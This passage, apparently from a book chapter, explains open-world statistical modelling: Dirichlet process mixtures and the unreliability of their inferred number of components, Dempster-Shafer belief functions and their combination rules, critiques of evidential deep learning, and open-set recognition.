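Neural networks now do most of this work. They convert short stretches of speech into lists of numbers that differ between voices, and then either a clustering step or the network itself determines who spoke when. A common clustering step, VBx, is still a hidden Markov model with a state for each speaker and a strong tendency to stay in the same state. However, it starts with a finite number of speakers and drops the unneeded ones. Researchers still use the sticky infinite model to study animal behaviour. Keypoint-MoSeq, a program released in the 2020s, uses it to divide videos of mice into short, recurring movements.

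### What a new component can look like

A nonparametric prior always allows another component, but that component's properties must come from the base distribution. In the example with points at 4 and 10, a new cluster could have its centre anywhere, but it had to be a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The model would split data from one wide or ring-shaped cluster into several narrow clusters.

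Under the formal definition of the Dirichlet process, the expected share of any region is its probability under the base distribution. A share can't be negative, so if the base distribution gives a region zero probability, every component has zero probability of being there, however many components there are. A prior of zero in Bayes' rule causes the same problem. For example, every new topic in the nematode abstracts is a distribution over the same 5,699 words, so a word outside that vocabulary has probability zero no matter how many topics the model adds. Likewise, the states in the *Alice* model can produce only 26 letters and a space, so no state can produce a digit.

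A region with a small positive probability is possible but hard for a sampler to reach. Fox and colleagues' sampler created each new speaker by drawing voice parameters from the base distribution. Because these parameters had so many dimensions, most draws would not resemble any speaker in the room. Fox and colleagues therefore centred the base distribution on the average of the recording. This makes typical voices easier to find but unusual ones less probable.

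The meetings also contained non-speech sounds and moments when two people spoke at once. A separate program removed non-speech before the analysis but missed some. The model could assign the remaining non-speech and the overlapping speech to a new state or an existing one, but every state represented one speaker. If the filter missed a dog's bark, for example, the model could at best treat it as another speaker.

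## Whether the inferred number of components can be trusted

A model that can count a dog's bark as a speaker may report the wrong number of speakers. There is still a tempting argument for trusting such counts:

1. The prior allows any number of components.
2. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the truth.
3. With enough data, the number of components in the posterior is therefore the true number.

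The first step is correct if we count only the components that appear in the data, since a Dirichlet process has infinitely many in total. The second step can fail even if the model's components have the right shape. If the shape is wrong, the posterior may recover the right overall distribution and still give a meaningless number of components.

The argument also depends on there being a true number of components. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, point out that clusters of documents or images are often just a convenient way to sort them. But a recording of several neurons comes from a definite number of cells.

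### Extra clusters in data from a single bell curve

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, apply a Dirichlet process mixture to data from a single standard normal distribution, so the correct number of clusters is one. The model's components are also normal with standard deviation 1, the base distribution for their means is standard normal, and the concentration parameter α is fixed at 1. They show with a short calculation that the posterior probability of one cluster cannot settle above about 0.74 as the amount of data grows, and then prove that it falls to zero.

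Under the Chinese restaurant process, the prior probability that 100 data points all share one cluster is 1/100. The probability that a particular point is alone and the other 99 share a cluster is only 1/9,900, but any of the 100 points could be alone, so the total is 1/99. The prior therefore makes one cluster plus a stray point about as probable as a single cluster. This remains true for a million points, because more points could be the stray one.

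The data don't rule out the stray point either. Moving a point into its own cluster multiplies the probability of the data by about 0.7 if the point is at the centre, 1.9 if it is two standard deviations away, and 6.7 if it is three away. This factor averages 1 over all points. In a very large dataset, the odds of one stray point against none are therefore about 1 to 1.

The same calculation gives odds of 1/2 for splitting off a pair, 1/3 for three points, and so on. These odds add up to 2.9 for groups of up to ten points and 7.5 for groups of up to 1,000. The sum grows without limit, so the probability of a single cluster shrinks towards zero, although very slowly.

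*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends the result to many other component distributions, including the multivariate normal and the Poisson. With α fixed, the posterior probability of the true number of components does not converge to 1. Miller and Harrison attribute this mainly to the prior on cluster sizes. If a Dirichlet process divides 100 items into two clusters, the probability that one cluster has a single item is 0.20. For 10,000 items, it is still 0.10.

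These extra clusters matter when somebody acts on the count. To help with conservation, biologists collected genetic samples from 216 impalas of two subspecies, one of them rare. Other researchers later used a Dirichlet process mixture to infer the number of populations from the same samples. Biologists studying avocados, sardines and geckos have since used the software.

Many users ignore tiny clusters. This often gives a more sensible number, but it can also discard a rare population with few samples. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) proves inconsistency for a wider family of priors and says that Merge-Truncate-Merge, a more systematic clean-up procedure, may recover the right number.

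### Priors that can recover the true number

Miller and Harrison recommend a different prior for data from finitely many components. Their model puts a prior on the number of components, as a BLOG number statement does, and then draws the components' weights. If this model divides 100 items into two clusters, every split of sizes is equally probable under their usual settings, so the probability that one cluster has a single item is 0.02. For 10,000 items it is 0.0002, so single-item clusters become less probable as the data grow.

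With this prior, the posterior converges to the true number of components for almost all parameter values, if the real components belong to the family the model assumes. In a simulation with three groups and up to 1,000 points, it concentrated on three, while the Dirichlet process posterior did not. But convergence can require a lot of data. In a standard test case, the speeds of 82 galaxies, five and six components were the most probable, at 0.19 each, and every number from three to nine had a probability of at least 0.06.

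The other approach keeps the Dirichlet process but puts a prior on α, as most users already do. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that this can be enough for consistency. When the data contain few clusters, the posterior for α moves towards zero, making each additional cluster less probable by a factor that grows like the logarithm of the number of data points.

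The theorem requires a prior on α that behaves smoothly near zero and gives little probability to large values. Each component must have the correct shape and a limited range, like a uniform distribution or a bell curve with its tails cut off, and the components must not overlap. For ordinary bell curves, the proof covers only the artificial case where every data point has the same value.

A logarithm also grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand points and a million, which may be why the theorem is of limited help in practice. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reports tests on 50 simulated datasets with four components each. Even with 10,000 points, Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of components more than models with a prior on a finite number of components did. The worst overestimates came from a version with extra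 priors on its parameters.

*CliPS* (2026) lists both approaches as current strategies, along with a third, the sparse finite mixture. A sparse finite mixture starts with more components than necessary and uses a prior that tends to leave the surplus ones empty. None of the three approaches guarantees the right number of components if the model assumes the wrong shape for them.

### A wrong shape makes the number grow

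A mixture model with a prior on a finite number of components recovers the true number when the assumed shape of the components is correct. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every fixed number of components goes to zero as the amount of data grows, and the most probable number increases without limit.

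The proof first shows that the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the one that produced the data. It then shows that if this distribution is not exactly a finite mixture of the model's components, mixtures with any fixed maximum number of components can get only so close to it. The posterior probability of any given number of components therefore approaches zero as the data grow. The theorem requires that larger mixtures can approximate the true distribution as closely as we like and that the prior allows for these approximations. Normal components with unknown means and variances meet the theorem's conditions on component shape.

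Suppose the data come from a single skewed group with a long right tail, and the model fits them with bell curves. A bell curve is symmetric, so one alone puts too little probability in the tail. A second, wider curve can cover the tail, a third can correct the fit between them, and more curves can make smaller and smaller corrections.

Say that the second component raises the log-likelihood by 0.05 per data point, the third by another 0.005 and the fourth by another 0.0005. Each component also adds three parameters (a mean, a variance and a weight), which costs roughly 1.5 × log n for n data points. The posterior favours adding a component when the total gain exceeds this cost:

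| Data points | Cost per component | Gain from second | Gain from third | Gain from fourth | Favoured number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 500 | 50 | 5 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 17.3 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 4 |

The gains grow in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. At 10,000 points, the odds favour three components over two by about 5 × 10¹⁵ to one, and three over four by about 6,700 to one. Someone with only this dataset would conclude that there are almost certainly three groups, but with ten times as much data they would be just as sure that there are four.

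*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) shows the same effect in a simulation with two skewed groups. The posterior shifted towards more and more components as the dataset grew. At 10,000 points, a typical posterior sample had many small components, which obscured the two real groups.

Cai and colleagues ran a similar test with data from heavy-tailed Laplace distributions. The inferred number of components again grew with the amount of data, whereas it settled at the correct value when the data came from normal distributions. They also replaced 1 per cent of the data from a mixture of two normal distributions with points from a Laplace distribution centred elsewhere. A third component could reasonably describe those points, but the estimate did not settle at three.

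Real data can behave the same way. Cai and colleagues found the expected number of cell types when they used 100 mouse brain cells, but the number kept rising as they added more of the 3,008 cells in the dataset. Miller and Harrison applied normal mixtures to the activity of 1,081 genes in 72 leukaemia patients. Both their finite model and a Dirichlet process mixture found three clusters, which matched three known types of leukaemia except for a few patients. This match may also depend on the sample size, so we should be cautious about it.

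Setting a maximum number of components doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum. For Dirichlet process mixtures, Cai and colleagues only conjecture that the inferred number of components grows without limit when the assumed component shape is wrong. Ascolani and colleagues expect the same, even with a prior on the concentration parameter α.

### What the extra components leave intact

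A density estimate can be very good even when the number of components is wrong. Adding a component with a weight of 0.001, or splitting one skewed group into three overlapping components, may hardly change the estimated density or may even make it more accurate. In the simulation with three groups, Miller and Harrison found that the finite model and the Dirichlet process mixture gave remarkably similar density estimates. In their work on inconsistency, they therefore blame the way people use Dirichlet process mixtures, which they consider superb for estimating densities.

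So we can still use such a model to predict new data or flag points in regions of low density. The earlier tests on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the nematode abstracts measured prediction, so these results don't undermine them.

### Coarsened posteriors

The ordinary posterior assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data. Miller and Dunson instead assume that the model produced some unseen ideal data, and that the observed data are a slightly distorted version of it. They condition on the two datasets being close, and call the result a coarsened posterior. For one measure of closeness, a good approximation is to raise the likelihood to a power ζ between 0 and 1:

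coarsened posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ζ, where ζ = 1 / (1 + n/c)

The constant c sets how much distortion to tolerate, and a smaller c allows more. In effect, n data points count as only nζ. With c = 500, 100 points count as 83 and 10,000 count as 476, and no dataset counts as more than 500.

In the simplest example, an experiment succeeds half the time, but recording errors shift the observed rate to 0.51. With enough data, the ordinary posterior rejects the true rate of one half. The coarsened posterior continues to favour one half when c is set to 1 / (2 × 0.02²) = 1,250, which tolerates a shift of about 0.02. If the observed rate is 0.56, it correctly rejects one half. In the simulation with two skewed groups, the coarsened posterior settled on two components.

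The main difficulty is choosing c. In the table above, c = 100 would keep the favoured number at one however much data arrived, c = 1,000 at two, and c = 10,000 at three. The number now depends on how much misfit the analyst chose to ignore, not on the size of the dataset. A small c can also hide real groups. With c = 100, a group that makes up 1 per cent of a huge dataset counts for about as much as a single point.

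A coarsened posterior also never becomes certain, even with unlimited data, and it can be much more uncertain than necessary if the model is nearly right. With coarsening, the usual Gibbs sampler for mixtures, which assigns each point to a component, no longer works in its simple form.

### Better components and simpler summaries

Another remedy is to improve the model of each component. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (2025) considers data in which each item is a whole curve, such as a day of temperature readings, and compares the probability of opening a new cluster under different assumptions about the errors along a curve. Suppose a thermometer reads one standard deviation too high for all 24 hours. If the model treats the errors as independent, they multiply the curve's density by e⁻¹², or about 6 in a million, so the curve may well get its own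 cluster. If the model assumes that the errors move together, they count as one ordinary error, and the factor is about 0.6. The same kind of mistake led the citation program to infer a nonexistent book from copied misprints.

When each component can take a flexible shape, the data may not determine whether two bell curves are one group or two, as with the speakers' voices. Cai and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how the inferred number of components changes in such models as the data grow. They also warn that a more complex shape helps only if it is exactly right, which is rare with real data.

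*Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models* (2025) instead starts with a model that has too many components, then summarises its posterior with a simpler mixture or clustering. This separates fitting the data from describing it, but someone still has to decide how much detail the summary can lose.

A useful check is to fit the model to larger and larger samples of the same data. If the number of components keeps rising, the shape assumed for each component may be wrong, although larger samples can also reveal rare groups that are real. New components that sit on the tails and shoulders of existing groups are probably corrections to the shape. A model limited to one bell curve would fit the skewed data visibly badly, so somebody would notice the problem. An open model often makes up for the wrong shape by adding false components, so the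 fit looks good and the false components look like newly discovered groups.

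## Belief functions that leave mass outside the listed hypotheses

An open mixture model adds a component to fit data that none of its existing components fit. Belief functions can instead leave some belief uncommitted, without describing what else might be true. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the main ideas in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed them into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

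### Mass on sets of hypotheses

Dempster-Shafer theory starts from a finite list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, called the frame of discernment. Suppose a patient may have meningitis, a brain tumour or a concussion. Probability theory divides a total of 1 among the three diagnoses. A mass function m divides it among *sets* of diagnoses, so a doctor can support "meningitis or tumour" without favouring either. Each set A then has two values:

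Bel(A) = sum of m(X) over all non-empty sets X inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(X) over all sets X that overlap A

Belief is the support that A already has, and plausibility is the most it could gain if further information narrowed things down. Say a doctor puts 0.5 on meningitis, 0.2 on "meningitis or tumour" and 0.3 on the whole frame:

| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.5 | 1 |
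| Tumour | 0 | 0.5 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.3 |

The 0.3 on the whole frame means "one of these three, but I can't say which". A doctor who knows nothing puts all the mass there, which gives every diagnosis a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A doctor with good evidence that the three are equally common puts 1/3 on each, so belief and plausibility are both 1/3. A single probability of 1/3 per diagnosis would not distinguish the two doctors.

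Mass on the empty set instead represents the possibility that none of the listed hypotheses is true. If the doctor moved the 0.3 from the frame to the empty set, the plausibility of meningitis would fall from 1 to 0.7 and that of a concussion from 0.3 to 0. Shafer required the empty set to have zero mass because he assumed the frame was complete.

### Zadeh's example

To combine two independent sources, we multiply each mass from one by each mass from the other and assign the product to the intersection of the sets those two masses were on. If the sets don't overlap, the product goes to the empty set.

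Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised a famous objection to this procedure. In his example, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to a concussion and 0.01 to a tumour.

| | Meningitis 0.99 | Tumour 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Concussion 0.99 | empty set: 0.9801 | empty set: 0.0099 |
| Tumour 0.01 | empty set: 0.0099 | tumour: 0.0001 |

The empty set receives 0.9999 in total and the tumour 0.0001. Dempster's rule then discards the mass on the empty set and rescales the rest to sum to one, much as Bayes' rule divides by P(D). The tumour ends up with 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

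*General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that the result can be independent of the numbers. If both doctors had given the tumour a mass of one in a million, or 0.4, its combined mass would still be 1.

Rolf Haenni defended the rule. According to the summary in *Generalized Evidence Theory* (Deng, 2014), he argued that a strange result may come from a bad model of the situation, in which case changing the rule is the wrong remedy. In this example, each doctor gave the other's favoured diagnosis a plausibility of zero. If both doctors are completely reliable and the list of diagnoses is complete, a tumour is the only possibility left. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, replies that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. But the original is a problem only if one doubts the doctors or the list, and the inputs include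 no such doubt.

### Smets's open world

In Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, the masses don't have to be rescaled, so he kept the combined result of 0.9999 for the empty set and 0.0001 for a tumour. He traced this decision to a conversation with Zadeh and Ronald Yager in a restaurant in Acapulco in 1980.

In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (2013, first published in 1992), Smets gives two arguments against rescaling. One is that a set's plausibility can't increase, because it is by definition the most support the set could ever receive. Suppose a doctor assigns a mass of 0.7 to meningitis and 0.3 to "tumour or concussion", and a test then rules out meningitis. Rescaling would raise the plausibility of "tumour or concussion" from 0.3 to 1, so Smets concludes that the 0.7 must go to the empty set instead. He concedes that a critic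 could reject this definition of plausibility.

In his other argument, which concerns mixtures, Smets requires the same answer whether we average two states of belief before or after ruling out a hypothesis. Suppose a coin toss decides between one state with 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on a tumour, and another with 0.1 on meningitis and 0.9 on a concussion. If we rule out meningitis without rescaling, a tumour gets 0.05 in either order. With rescaling, it gets 0.1 if we average first and 0.5 if we average afterwards.

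A Bayesian would reject this requirement. Ruling out meningitis is also evidence about the coin, since it was nine times as likely in one state as in the other. Once we update the probabilities of heads and tails, both orders give 0.1. The argument therefore supports unscaled masses only for people who already want belief to behave differently from probability.

Smets gives two readings of the mass on the empty set. In the first, it measures the contradiction within a person's evidence. In the second, which makes the model an open-world one, the person has listed only the possibilities they could think of, and the empty set holds the belief that would have gone to the possibilities they left out.

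### Where empty-set mass comes from

In Deng's example of an open world, an air force knows that its enemy has fighters of types A, B and C, but not that the enemy has secretly developed a type D. When a D flies past, one radar may report an A and another a C. If the radars' masses are the same as the two doctors', 0.9999 goes to the empty set, and the open-world reading is correct.

A faulty radar can produce the same masses. If the aircraft is an ordinary A and the second radar is faulty, the list of types is complete and the right response is to repair the radar.

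Mass can also end up on the empty set when the list of hypotheses is complete and the sources are reliable. Suppose one radar assigns mass 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and its report reaches headquarters twice by different routes. A program that treats the two copies as independent assigns 0.36 to A, 0.16 to B and 0.48 to the empty set, because it counts A from one copy and B from the other as a conflict. With ten copies, the mass on the empty set rises to 0.994.

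The same arithmetic applies to ten separate radars that all give 0.6 and 0.4, so the mass on the empty set also tends to rise with the number of reports. A fixed alarm threshold, such as 0.5, would therefore mean something different for two radars than for ten. Smets says that more conflict gives more reason to reconsider the evidence, but that there is no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable conflict. Deciding which evidence to distrust requires information from outside the model.

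An unlisted hypothesis doesn't always put mass on the empty set, because that mass reflects disagreement between sources, and the sources may all make the same mistake. If both radars mistake the D for an A, and each puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on the whole frame, the combined mass is 0.99 on A, 0.01 on the frame and nothing on the empty set.

### Discounting and other rules

One remedy is to discount the sources before combining them. If we consider a doctor 90 per cent reliable, we multiply each of the doctor's masses by 0.9 and move the remaining 0.1 to the whole frame. In Zadeh's example, Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and a concussion 0.47 each, a tumour 0.01 and the frame 0.05. Even at 99 per cent reliability, the two leading diagnoses get 0.49 each.

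*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that discounting doesn't fix the rule when conflict remains high. With 90 per cent reliability, the empty set still gets 0.81 before rescaling. The result is still reasonable if the list of diagnoses is complete, but otherwise discounting hides the problem, because all the final mass is on listed diagnoses.

Other researchers have changed the rule. Applied to Zadeh's original numbers, some of the best-known alternatives give the following masses:

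| Rule | What happens to the conflicting mass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | rescaled away | tumour 1 |
| Smets | stays on the empty set | empty set 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Yager | moves to the whole frame | frame 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade | moves to "one or the other" | meningitis or concussion 0.9801, other pairs 0.0099 each, tumour 0.0001 |
| Proportional redistribution | shared out by each diagnosis's total mass | meningitis and concussion 0.495 each, tumour 0.01 |

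Each rule assumes a reason why the sources disagree. Dubois and Prade's rule makes sense if at least one doctor is right. Yager's rule assumes the list of hypotheses is complete, because it changes "perhaps none of these" into "one of these, but I can't say which". We can't tell from the masses alone which assumption is correct. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) proposes another rule and judges it partly by whether two strongly supported, conflicting hypotheses each end up with a mass near 0.5. That test also assumes that one of the two is true.

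Deng's generalised evidence theory lets each source put mass on the empty set from the start. He argues that if the world is open, the possibility that the truth lies outside the listed hypotheses should be part of the sources' original reports, rather than arise only from combining them. His rule multiplies the two empty-set masses and rescales the other masses to sum to the remainder. In one of his examples, the sources give the empty set 0.6 and 0.7, so its combined mass is 0.42. The remaining 0.58 goes to hypotheses a (0.387) and b (0.193).

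The combined 0.42 is lower than either source's figure, although both sources put more than half their mass on an unlisted hypothesis. The effect gets worse with more sources. If ten sources each put 0.7 on the empty set and 0.3 on a, the rule leaves 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, on the empty set and assigns 0.97 to a. Dempster's rule would also assign 0.97 to a if the 0.7 had been on the whole frame, which represents ignorance, so in this case Deng's rule treats belief in an unlisted hypothesis as ignorance.

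The theory also leaves the result of Zadeh's example unchanged. Neither doctor assigned any mass to the empty set, so Deng's rule reduces to Dempster's and gives the tumour a mass of 1. *A new approach for generation of generalized basic probability assignment* (2020) uses a later version of the rule, intended to correct the original's shortcomings.

### Decisions close the world again

Smets separated holding beliefs from acting on them. To make a decision, we convert the masses into ordinary probabilities with the pignistic transform, named after the Latin word for a stake in a bet. It divides the mass of each set equally among the set's members and rescales:

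BetP(h) = sum over sets A that contain h of [m(A) / number of hypotheses in A] / [1 − m(∅)]

Here ∅ is the empty set. Dividing by 1 − m(∅) removes its mass. In Zadeh's example, the tumour's betting probability is 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1, the same answer that Smets had refused to accept as a belief. (If all the mass is on the empty set, the formula divides by zero.)

A doctor who used only these probabilities would treat the patient for a tumour. The 0.9999 can affect the decision only if somebody checks it before the conversion, for instance by using a rule to order more tests when it is high. Deng wrote in 2014 that, as far as he knew, people still applied the transferable belief model only to closed worlds.

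### Sensor fusion and classification

Engineers use belief functions mainly to combine sensor readings, because a single sensor often can't distinguish all the hypotheses. For instance, a radar that measures only size could assign its mass to "A or B", and another instrument could then distinguish A from B. *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* applies the theory to identifying aircraft and warns that when conflict is close to 1, Dempster's rule divides by a tiny number, so rounding errors can make the results unstable. More recently, *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) uses belief functions to combine the evidence from different types of input to a classifier.

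*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) lists belief-function versions of many standard classifiers, including decision trees and neural networks. In the nearest-neighbour version, each nearby training example puts some mass on its own class and the rest on the whole frame, with less going to the class the farther away the example is. An input far from all the training data therefore leaves nearly all the mass on the frame. If the input is a fox and the only classes are dog and cat, that mass supports "dog or cat" without favouring either, which is more cautious than "dog" but still wrong.

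### Evidential deep learning

The same is true of evidential deep learning, now the most popular use of these ideas with neural networks. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax layer with one that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes. The masses are

belief in class k = eₖ / S

uncertainty u = K / S, where S = e₁ + … + e_K + K

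The uncertainty u, also called vacuity, is mass on the whole frame, and no mass goes to the empty set. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for the first, S is 50, so the belief in that class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2. The predicted probabilities divide the vacuity equally among the classes, giving 0.82 for the first and 0.02 for each of the others. With no evidence, the vacuity is 1 and every class has a probability of 0.1.

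Training penalises the network for wrong predictions and for evidence in favour of wrong classes. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1, an ordinary softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees. The evidential network's vacuity rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also reported that the evidential network detected unfamiliar inputs much better than Bayesian neural networks did.

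Critics have since questioned whether vacuity measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink as training data accumulate. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proved that many evidential deep learning methods fit the network's output to a fixed target that doesn't depend on the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, accuracy improved with more data while the reported uncertainty stayed almost constant.

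In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) give the vacuity at every training point as K / (K + ν), where K is the number of classes and ν is a setting the user chooses. This holds for a common training objective, the usual uniform prior and a sufficiently flexible network. With ten classes and ν = 40, the vacuity is 0.2 whether there are a thousand training images or a million. Changing ν to 90 would halve it. Carlotti and colleagues propose replacing ν with an estimate of how many training examples lie near the input. With ten classes, the vacuity would then still be 0.2 with 40 nearby examples, but 0.024 with 400 and 1 with none.

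These results don't rule out using vacuity to rank inputs. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) answer no to the question in their title, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, but note that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires them to score higher than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues likewise consider the methods useful as out-of-distribution detectors. For better uncertainty estimates, they recommend training several networks on different subsets of the data and then training one evidential network to imitate the group.

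Some of the evidence for good rankings is also weak. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, re-examined a language model trained on four-option multiple-choice questions. Published code scored an unfamiliar set of questions as though they had five options, although over 99 per cent had four. Since vacuity is K / S, the extra option made the unfamiliar questions look more uncertain. The chance that a random unfamiliar question scored higher than a familiar one was 0.855 with the mistake and 0.546 without it, where 0.5 is guessing. On mathematics questions, which differed more from the training data, the corrected figure was still 0.918. The same setting had spread to several codebases, including one for a 2025 conference paper.

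Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tested whether vacuity reflects how often a network has seen an input. He trained small networks to predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* and counted how often each eight-character context appeared in the training text. With standard evidential training, the network's total evidence had almost no correlation with these counts (0.001) after controlling for its confidence. When he trained the evidence output on the counts directly, the correlation rose to 0.201 on contexts whose counts he had withheld. Vacuity could then identify unseen contexts fairly well, but it was much worse than ordinary entropy at identifying wrong predictions. The study is small and uses only one novel, but it shows that how often a network has seen an input is different from how likely it is to be right about it.

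By 2026, the dispute was more about whether a useful heuristic is good enough than about the mathematics. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism but uses evidential learning anyway, as a practical proxy for uncertainty. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, still reports vacuity as its measure of epistemic uncertainty for evidential networks.

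## Classifiers that can answer "none of the above"

An evidential network can indicate when evidence is weak, but it still divides all of its probability among the listed classes. Open-set recognition adds the answer "unknown" for inputs from classes that were not in the training data. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. In one of its examples, a biologist wants to recognize a single species of fish but cannot collect training examples of everything else that might appear in a picture.

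### Which inputs to reject

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from the training data, and it doesn't have to classify the rest. It could flag the dog in a raincoat from the first section, whereas an open-set classifier should answer "dog". Tamang and colleagues call a change in appearance "covariate shift" and the arrival of new classes "semantic shift". Open-set recognition deals only with semantic shift. In practice the two fields overlap heavily, as *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes, and many of the same scores are used in both.

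Anomaly detection looks for unusual cases among normal ones, usually without sorting the normal ones into classes. For a classifier trained on dogs and cats, a three-legged dog is an anomaly from a known class, while a fox belongs to an unknown class even if half the pictures it has to classify show foxes.

The oldest related method is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the optimal rule for when to decline. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule in terms of penalties, so that the classifier should decline when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for declining, the classifier declines whenever the highest posterior probability is below 0.9.

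For the earlier mixture of two equally weighted bell curves centred at 0 and 4, Chow's rule rejects points between about 1.45 and 2.55, where either component could be the source. It accepts the point at 10, because the odds there favour the component centred at 4 by 79 trillion to one. The rule is optimal if the posteriors are right, which requires a complete list of classes.

### Open space

Scheirer and colleagues measure how far a test departs from a closed list with a quantity called openness:

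openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the system has to identify. Suppose it trains on 10 classes and has to identify all of them. If the test contains only those 10, the openness is 0. With 10 unknown classes added it is 0.18, with 90 it is 0.57, and with 990 it is 0.86. The formula counts classes but ignores how similar they are, so adding ten unknown dog breeds to a dog classifier's test would increase openness as much as adding ten kinds of lorry. It also requires the number of unknown classes, which we know for a test but not for the world outside it.

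Their other idea, open space risk, concerns where in the input space a classifier assigns known labels. Open space is the part of the input space far from any training example. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose it labels an object "dog" whenever ear length plus snout length exceeds 20 centimetres. It would also label an object with ten-metre ears "dog", and the total would exceed the threshold by more than any real dog's would. Because the classifier's boundary is flat, everything on one side of it is labelled "dog", however far away.

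To put a number on this, Scheirer and colleagues draw a very large ball around the training data and compare volumes inside it:

open space risk = volume of open space labelled "dog" / total volume labelled "dog"

If the training data fit in a ball of radius 1, the large ball has radius 10, and the boundary passes through their common centre, then the risk with two features is 1 − (1/10)², or 0.99. With ten features it is 1 − (1/10)¹⁰. In both cases, nearly all of the region that the classifier assigns to a known class lies outside the ball that contains the training data.

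A classifier could bring this risk to zero by rejecting everything, so the formal goal is to minimise the open space risk plus a multiple of the error on the training data. Scheirer and colleagues' method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first. "Dog" might then require a total between 20 and 40 centimetres, which excludes the ten-metre ears. But the slab between the two boundaries still extends forever in every other direction, so an object with the right total could weigh a thousand tonnes. They put the slab's risk at zero because it fills a vanishing share of the whole ball. The risk would still approach 1 under the ratio above, whose denominator is the territory labelled "dog" rather than the whole ball.

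Volume is also a crude measure of risk, because most of open space will never contain a real picture, and the raccoon that looks like a dog lies close to the dogs. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions could be more precise, but these would need assumptions about how often unknown classes occur and what they look like.

### An explicit "other" class

The most direct remedy is to add an "other" class with its own prior and likelihood. In the first section's example, where the input matched none of the three classes, each of those classes now has a prior of 0.33 and "other" has a prior of 0.01. The input has a likelihood of 10⁻⁸ under the best-fitting class and a negligible likelihood under the remaining two.

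| | Good match | No match, broad "other" | No match, very broad "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under class 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Likelihood under "other" | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Probability of "other" | 0.00003 | 0.997 | 0.03 |

In the middle column, "other" scores 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ against 0.33 × 10⁻⁸ = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ for class 1, so it wins easily. The last column has the same input and known classes, but "other" loses.

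The difference comes entirely from how widely we spread the density of "other". If there is a single measured feature and "other" is uniform over a range of 10,000 units, its density is 10⁻⁴. Over a range of 100 million units, it is 10⁻⁸. The two answers are equally probable at a range of about 3 million units. Widening the range to allow for stranger inputs therefore makes the classifier *less* likely to label any particular input "other". We have to choose some range because, as Scheirer and colleagues point out, a constant density over an infinite space can't integrate to 1.

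The choice of distribution for "other" matters far more when there are many features. If the distribution is twice as wide as it should be in each of 100 features, its density is too low by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Data from the known classes can't correct this error, because nobody has measured the density of everything that isn't a dog or a cat.

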